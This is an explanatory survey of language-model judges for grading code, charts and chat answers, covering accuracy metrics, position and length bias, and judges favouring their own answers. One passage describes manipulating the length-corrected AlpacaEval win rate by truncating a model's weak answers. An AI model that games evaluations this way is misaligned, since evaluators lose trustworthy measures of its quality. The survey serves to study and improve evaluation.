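# Model Judges, Program Execution, Image Comparison and Proof: Grading Generated Code and Figures

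## What a model judge is and how a grader is itself tested

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, following instructions in a prompt. Researchers also call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. If the output is an image, the judge is a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. Developers use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and as a reward signal in training. The method spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported high agreement between model judges and people on chat answers. By August 2025, *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had counted 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, most of which had a model grade generated code.

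### Why open-ended output is hard to grade

Many different outputs can satisfy a request for a program, an essay or a chart, so a short script can't mark them against an answer key as it would a multiple-choice exam. Suppose the task is to report whether a whole number n is even, and the reference answer is `return n % 2 == 0`. The line `return not n & 1` looks different but is also correct, while `return n % 2 == 1` differs from the reference answer by one character and is wrong for every input.

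Older automatic scores measure this kind of resemblance. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many short runs of consecutive words an output shares with a reference answer. That works tolerably for prose, where a close paraphrase usually keeps the meaning. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) points out that in code, a tiny edit can change whether a program is correct, and correct solutions often share little wording. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that wrong programs often get higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

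In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) measured how well overlap scores track correctness. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum over its intermediate values, and compiled them. A language model then translated the compiled code back into a higher-level form. They recompiled and ran each translation and compared its checksum with the original. For programs compiled without optimisation, passing and failing translations had the same average BLEU score, 0.77. Across two compiler settings and three overlap scores, the correlation with correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35. The highest correlation was for CodeBLEU, a variant that also takes program structure into account, so overlap carries some signal, but far too little to use for grading.

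The obvious alternative to a model judge is a human one. He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialist knowledge. A model judge is much cheaper. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive commercial models grade 5,003 items, each a single criterion applied to one text. The runs cost roughly $1.80, $4.20 and $20.50 and took between 14 minutes and an hour and three quarters. A person spending one minute per item would need 83 hours. A model judge also needs no reference answer, only the request, the output and an instruction, and it can explain its verdict.

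### Three forms of judging

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. A prompt for it might read:

> Here is a task and two programs, A and B. Which program does the task better? Answer A, B or tie.

The result is a win rate, which is useful for ranking models. It doesn't show whether the winner is good, because when both programs are broken, one still wins unless the judge calls a tie. Forcing a choice can also make answers of similar quality look different. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare pairs of good answers and also score each answer separately. The judges kept picking winners, even though the scores they gave the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

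Pointwise scoring shows the judge a single output and asks for a score or a pass/fail verdict:

> Here is a task and a program. Does the program do what the task asks? Answer yes or no.

This form of grading estimates how often a model is right, which a win rate cannot do. But scores on a numerical scale are noisy. Yagubyan puts the margin of error of a single score at about 1.2 points out of ten, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 means very little.

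A rubric breaks the question into separate yes/no criteria:

> The program should return the median of a list. Answer yes or no to each statement. (1) For a list of odd length, it returns the middle value. (2) For a list of even length, it returns the mean of the two middle values. (3) It leaves the original list unchanged.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows its vocabulary for rubrics from education. A holistic grade is one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Here, "rubric" means the atomic kind. Its advantage over a single grade is that it shows which criterion was failed.

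A judge can read the whole rubric at once or take one criterion per request. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion separately, so two judges and ten criteria make twenty requests. This is meant to stop a good impression on one criterion from affecting the rest. In the runs by Rao and Callison-Burch, grading criteria separately cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as grading whole rubrics. The wording of the criteria also matters. *PReMISE* (2026) treats one model with two different rubrics as two different graders, so any measured error rate applies to a particular pair of model and prompt.

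### Running, comparing and proving

Code can be run, which gives a firmer basis for grading than a model's opinion. An execution-based check runs the generated program on chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with what the task requires. This needs a set of tests and an environment with the right language version, libraries and data. Both take work, and both can be faulty. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, inspected CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems. In 59 of the problems, the official solution failed its own tests. In nine of the Java problems an empty function passed, and in another 17 a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed. Even good tests check only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

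If the task is to redraw an existing chart, a grader can run the generated code to produce an image (rendering) and measure how close it is to the original. A pixel-level metric compares the colour values at each point of the two images, while a feature-based metric passes both images through a neural network and compares the resulting representations. Both need code that runs without crashing and a reference image, so neither can grade a figure that nobody has drawn before. Like BLEU, they also use similarity as a proxy for correctness. A pixel-level metric can penalise a new colour scheme that leaves the data unchanged more than a bar at the wrong height that misinforms the reader, because the colour change alters more pixels.

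A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. It needs a formal specification, which states in a logical language what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies each step. Finding the proof may be hard, but mistakes in the specification are easier to miss. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input. A specification is faithful if it captures the informal request, but the checker can't test this because it has no access to that request.

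### Grading the grader

Testing how good a judge is requires cases with a known answer, called the ground truth, such as a test result or an expert's label. Crupi and colleagues gave eight models a problem description and a candidate function, asked whether the function was correct, and then ran the tests. They excluded defective problems. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, and it still accepted wrong functions in 50% of cases.

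One percentage rarely describes a judge well. Take 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct and 50 wrong, and a judge that gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Four figures follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (45 + 35) / 100 = 80%.
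- Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects: 35 / 50 = 70%.
- The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact wrong: 15 / 60 = 25%.

The last two rates are easy to confuse. This judge accepts 15 wrong outputs, which are 30% of the 50 wrong outputs and 25% of the 60 outputs it accepts.

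A judge that accepted all 100 outputs above would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Its accuracy and accepted-error rate would both be 50%. Reporting only its sensitivity would hide its failure to reject any wrong output. Real judges can come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on programming feedback for 366 faulty high-school programs and found that they recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would have an accepted-error rate of about 44% on the same 100 outputs.

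*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) stresses that sensitivity and specificity are useful in practice because they do not depend on the share of outputs that are correct. The accepted-error rate depends heavily on that share. If the judge in the table grades 100 outputs of which only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 of the correct ones and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. Its accepted-error rate rises from 25% to 75%, although the judge has not changed. A judge may therefore look safe on a strong model's outputs but be useless on a weak model's, because more of those are wrong.

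Accuracy can also mislead because guessing between two options is right about 50% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) therefore reports Cohen's kappa for the 21 judges it compares. Kappa is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement with the ground truth and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Zero means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge in the table has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, Llama 3.3 70B matched 66% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.28.

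Judge errors also distort the scores of the models under test. In the table the judge accepts 60 outputs, so a benchmark would report 60% where the truth is 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with these same error rates and show that it overstates a model's accuracy whenever the true figure is below 75% and understates it above. If one knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, from a sample that people have also labelled, one can undo the distortion:

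true accuracy = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the correct value. The denominator is Youden's J. It is zero for the judge that accepts everything, and no correction is possible because that judge gives every model 100%.

The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every model's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption failed badly for one judge on biology questions. The judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying error rates measured on one model to another can then make the worse model look better.

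### Inconsistency and systematic error

A judge can make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. It is inconsistent if it gives the same case different verdicts on repeated runs. It has a systematic error if it tends to err in one direction, such as favouring longer answers or accepting too often.

Yagubyan measured inconsistency by having two OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's majority verdict. Verdicts on about half the pairs were nearly stable, but for each judge eight of the 29 had a rate above 20%. The study is small. The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality, so ordinary pairs would probably give a lower figure. The order of the answers varied between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to order rather than chance. Setting the temperature, which controls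 the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This favours the judge's most frequent verdict, whether or not it is correct. If a judge is right on a given case in 80% of independent runs, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If it is right in only 40% of runs, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to reproduce the 50-run majority with 95% probability, but that majority can itself be wrong.

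*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) checked votes against ground truth on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answer pairs. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right in 46.3% of cases with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors hardly varied from run to run, so voting removed few of them. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states formally that the bias term in a judge's error does not shrink as the number of calls grows.

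High consistency can therefore be misleading. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect consistency. Yet it favoured one of the two positions in the prompt in about 69% of its verdicts, while an unbiased judge would be near 50%.

Using a different model helps only if it errs on different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 items on which a cheap classifier had been wrong and most confident, and looked up the verdicts of three language-model judges from three companies. In 96% of those verdicts, the judge gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with human ratings of essays, dialogues and chat replies. The raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' criteria, so some of the shared error may come from the instructions.

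## Chat answers shown in two orders: the position effect

When a model judge compares two answers, the order in which they are shown can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured this position effect in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which established model judging. Their judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, are long out of date, but later studies still use their questions and their test.

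### The 2023 experiment

The 80 questions form a benchmark called MT-Bench, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged pairs of answers.

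Counting only verdicts that named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time on the opening questions, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With ties as a third verdict, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people, and guessing would give 33%.

This comparison favors GPT-4. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority can therefore match individuals more often than they match each other. The 85% also leaves out every pair of answers on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed, because the team counted those as ties. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the models being compared were evenly matched to close to 100% when one was far better.

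To test the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed the two answers to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, favoured the first answer on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%, and almost all of their inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56%, so part of its bias was towards the label "Assistant A".

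The prompt had told the judges to ignore the order. A shorter prompt without that warning, and without the request for an explanation, left GPT-4 at 62.5%, so the warning did little. The explanations did not reveal the problem either. In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and described whichever came first as more detailed.

The test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which are often about equally good. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also differed by type of question, at 36% on humanities questions and 86% on maths and coding. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. Adding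 a reference answer to the prompt cut that to three.

The team also checked whether model judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but there was too little data to tell whether this was bias.

### How a lean distorts scores

Suppose a judge correctly picks the better answer in 60% of pairs, but can't tell the answers apart in the other 40% and picks the first one. If models X and Y are equally good and the prompt always lists X first, X wins half of the 60% and all of the 40%, for a total of 70%.

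Now suppose X is the better model and gives the better answer in 70% of pairs, both where the judge can tell which answer is better and where it can't. X wins 42% of all pairs on merit (70% of 60%), and another 40% go to whichever answer is listed first. X therefore wins 82% of pairs when its answers are listed first but only 42% when they are listed second, which makes it look like the worse model.

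| Measured win rate of X | X and Y equally good | X better in 70% of pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| X always first | 70% | 82% |
| X always second | 30% | 42% |
| Order chosen at random | 50% | 62% |
| Both orders, disagreement counted as a tie | 50% | 62% |

(A tie counts here as half a win.)

The judge's measured accuracy also depends on the order. The judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40%. If the better answer comes first half the time, a single pass gives an accuracy of 80%. The accuracy would be 100% on a test set that always put the better answer first. Norman and colleagues note that a standard way of loading RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, does this, so they shuffled the positions before testing their judges.

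### Consistency, direction and the quality gap

A judge that flips often need not lean in one direction, so the two properties need separate measures. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and used three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs, with an identical prompt, that give the judge's most common verdict.
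- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays with the same answer when the order changes.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the lean. It takes the number of inconsistent pairs that favour the second answer, subtracts the number that favour the first, and rescales the result to run from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second).

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97, a consistency of 0.82 and a fairness of 0.02, so it rarely changed its verdict at random and had almost no overall lean. Claude 3 Haiku did much worse on DevBench, with a stability of 0.90, a consistency of only 0.23 and a fairness of 0.75, which is a strong lean towards the second answer. It usually repeated its verdict when the answers stayed in the same order, so chance can't explain how often it reversed its verdict when they were swapped.

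The preference for one position also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22). Adding a third answer made weak judges less consistent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the gap in quality between the answers grew, while the length of the prompt hardly mattered. They measured the gap by how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, counting an inconsistent verdict as half a win. This measure produces part of the result, because frequent inconsistent verdicts pull the win rate toward 50% and make the gap look small. For example, if the judge is inconsistent on 60% of pairs, even a model that wins all the others scores only 40% + 30% = 70%.

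*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this circularity by taking the gap from human ratings, and found the same pattern. Six model judges compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and on 96% in the quarter with the largest. The direction of the bias was again unstable. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts and in 3% on the essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

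### Judges of 2025 and 2026

On ordinary chat answers, the effect has become small for the best judges. Norman and colleagues repeated the order test on MT-Bench answers with 17 judges, including models released up to March 2026. On average, 9.9% of verdicts changed with the order. The rate was 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 11.4% for GPT-5.4 and 18.9% for the small Qwen 3 8B. They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates might differ with it on.

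These numbers are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because that test used pairs of near-identical answers and the newer one used answers from models of very different ability. On JudgeBench, which is harder, the average rate rose to 17.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38%. The two best judges' rates fell from their MT-Bench levels to about 2% each.

Order still matters a great deal when the candidates are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries were nearly equal in length and very similar in content, and the judges had to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the best judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

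In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article was at the end of the prompt, and the first by 52 to 1 when it was at the start. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they must choose but find little difference in quality.

Rates are similar on other tasks. In *FiRE* (2026), judges of English-to-Chinese translations changed about a third of their verdicts when the order changed, though models trained to reason at length were generally more consistent. For chat answers that contained advertising, *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average error of 31.4% across eight judges, with 24.4% for the best.

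Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and calls the position effect negligible. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the correct verdict on identical answers is an obvious tie, and the judges of 2023 passed that test too. The result is therefore little evidence about how position affects verdicts on close but different answers.

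A judge's position bias on one task is also a poor predictor of its bias on another. In the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in about 46% to 54% of its verdicts. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second both times for 68 pairs and the first both times for 38.

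### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and to declare a winner only if both runs agree. Otherwise the result is a tie. For the judge in the worked example, the 40% of pairs it can't tell apart become ties, and two equally good models get equal scores.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. If only the overall win rate matters, choosing the order at random gives the same expected score with half the calls, as the table shows. But the individual verdicts remain unreliable, which matters if the judge is picking an answer for a user or supplying a training signal.

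Neither method recovers a difference the judge missed. In the example, X gives the better answer in 70% of pairs but scores only 62%, because the ties move the result towards 50%. Dropping the ties would restore 70%, but only because the example assumes that X is equally strong in the pairs the judge can and cannot tell apart. If the judge mostly follows position, little evidence may be left. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that one judge from Google's Gemma family followed the first position in about 88% of its single-order choices.

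Random guessing is harder to catch than a consistent preference for one position. Suppose the judge guesses at random in the 40% of pairs that it can't tell apart. Its two guesses name the same answer half the time, so 20% of all pairs get a winner by luck, and in half of those the winner is the worse answer. The remedy then leaves wrong verdicts on 10% of all pairs, compared with none when the judge always picked the first answer.

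Judging each pair of answers in both orders has moderately improved agreement with human verdicts. Soumik found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points. With a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning added, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The human verdicts include ties, so some of the improvement may come from the judge calling more ties.

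Better prompts can reduce the disagreement between the two runs. Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion separately. Together these changes cut that disagreement by 44–65% in every combination of judge and layout. In 2023, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and did not improve its agreement with people.

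Brocai and Becker argue that the remaining ties do little harm when the goal is to rank many items. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)). This probability is close to 50% when the two strengths are nearly equal, so a reversed verdict is then weak evidence about either item. A reversed verdict is strong evidence of an error if the strengths are far apart.

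Their results support this. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs, but its ranking had a 0.68 correlation with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% and reached 0.69. This helps little when comparing two leading models, because the close pairs are the ones that matter in that comparison.

### The preference for longer answers

Length can also sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which made the answers longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the longer version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

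The effect is harder to isolate with real answers, because a longer answer may also be more complete. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs before they controlled the length, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They had the models redraft each summary until it was close to 10% of its article's length. The longer summary still won 57%, with an average difference of about one word.

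Recent judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik had judges compare answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, using 50 pairs that he considered equal in quality. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which both slightly preferred the shorter answers. When he cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases. The judges that favoured padding could therefore also detect when extra length added content.

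Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and warn against generalising. A simple correlation also can't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in a set are slightly worse, a judge's preference for length may not show up in the correlation.

A benchmark can correct for length after the judging. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, in random order, and reports the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple change of prompt could greatly change the win rate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

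Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The first term represents the quality of the model relative to the baseline, and the last represents how the two compare on the particular instruction. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in the length difference counts for less. After the formula is fitted, setting the middle term to zero and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate for answers of equal length.

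If a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and φ = 1, then the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the other two terms are zero. The raw win rate is logistic(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0), or 50%.

For the GPT-4 baseline, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

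The length-corrected win rate could still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for shorter or longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, and leaving only its good ones intact, made the poor results look like an effect of length. GPT-4 answers treated this way had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate only to 12.2%.

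The correction also assumes that answers should be compared as if they were equally long. If a question needs a long answer and one model gives it, the correction may remove part of that model's advantage along with the bias.

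## Judges grading their own answers: self-preference measured against known results

Developers often use the same model, or two closely related models, to write answers and to grade them. If such a judge gives its own answers high marks, it may be biased, or those answers may actually be better. If one model solves 80 of 100 problems and another solves 50, even a perfect judge would prefer the first model's answers more often. Zheng and colleagues had this problem in 2023, when they couldn't tell whether GPT-4's preference for its own answers was bias.

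Self-preference here means a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs more than it overrates those of unrelated models. Measuring it requires an independent verdict on the judge's own answers, to show which ones it overrates. It also requires a comparison with how the judge rates other models' answers, because a judge that accepts every model's mistakes is lenient rather than self-preferring. Most early studies had only one of the two.

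### Separating merit from bias

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The team had no human ratings of the summaries, so the evidence of bias was indirect. If two models judge the same pairs of their summaries without bias, the rates at which they prefer their own should add up to 100% (for example, 55% and 45%). The sum was higher for every pair of models. It doesn't show which judge is biased, and part of the excess could come from the models preferring different kinds of summary, since a model that favours short summaries will probably write them too.

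*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares the judgments of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960). When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 42.5% (118 of 278). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

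Votes on such answers are partly a matter of taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, turned to maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, where an answer key or a set of tests settles who is right. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Their measure of undeserved preference is

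harmful self-preference = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer / pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the other is right

When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on the maths problems, it was correct in 96.6% of these pairs. Yet its harmful self-preference, the rate at which it picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and its rival's was right, was 86%. Both figures can hold because such cases were rare. For example, if the judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs and its rival's is correct in the other five, and the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are right (96%), but its harmful self-preference is 80%.

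Without an answer key, other models can act as the reference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the win rate that three other models gave a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave them itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The three reference judges gave it 54.5%, so if anything it underrated its own answers, although a comparison with only the 50.0% it got from Llama would have suggested bias. The reference judges are fallible too, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

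By this measure, small models were by far the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14B version by only 2.1. However, a very weak judge can get a high bias score without favouring its own answers. If its answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 40 points.

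### Other models' wrong answers as a control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object to this whole line of research because harmful self-preference can be measured only on questions the judge itself got wrong, where it is likely to judge badly no matter who wrote the answers. As a control, for each such question they took a wrong answer from another model and had the judge compare it with the same correct or better answer as before. They count only the judge's extra votes for its own wrong answer as self-preference.

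The bias disappeared for Qwen2.5-0.5B. On open-ended instructions, it gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of being better and other models' inferior answers practically the same chance, so it was guessing. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions with a probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging in general and 10.4% to the judge's own authorship. The abstract applies the 89.6% to something else, but the body and the conclusion agree on this reading. On the maths problems, the mean reduction in measured self-preference was 98.8%, but this average includes several models whose preference turned negative. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, though that figure is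 based on only 20 wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, but they argue that earlier studies attributed it to the wrong models.

The control also helps explain conflicting findings about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in large models, but Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more. Much of the small models' apparent bias is guesswork, and the models that still show clear bias after the control are mostly the larger ones.

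Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, likewise found no sign across 20 recent models that more capable models are less biased toward their own answers. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer over one of equal quality, then subtracted a baseline that excluded the judge's own answers. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores from two reference judges differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. But the two reference judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. Having the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

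### Instructions and program tests as rubrics

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined known answers with a comparison group and used more recent models. They took two benchmarks that a script can grade. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas, and each instruction became a yes/no criterion. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. Filtering left 5,685 tests for 177 problems. Twelve models from five families answered all the prompts and problems, then judged every answer one criterion at a time.

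For each judge, the team compared two error rates:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge accepts / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it accepts

Each share is the fraction of a model's incorrect outputs that the judge passed, which is one minus the judge's specificity on that model's outputs. "Unrelated" models are those outside the judge's own family, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. Its average share for the ten unrelated models was 1.88%, so the ratio is 38.0 / 1.88, or about 20.

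The table gives the ratios with 95% intervals. It includes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that has no answer key.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
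| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
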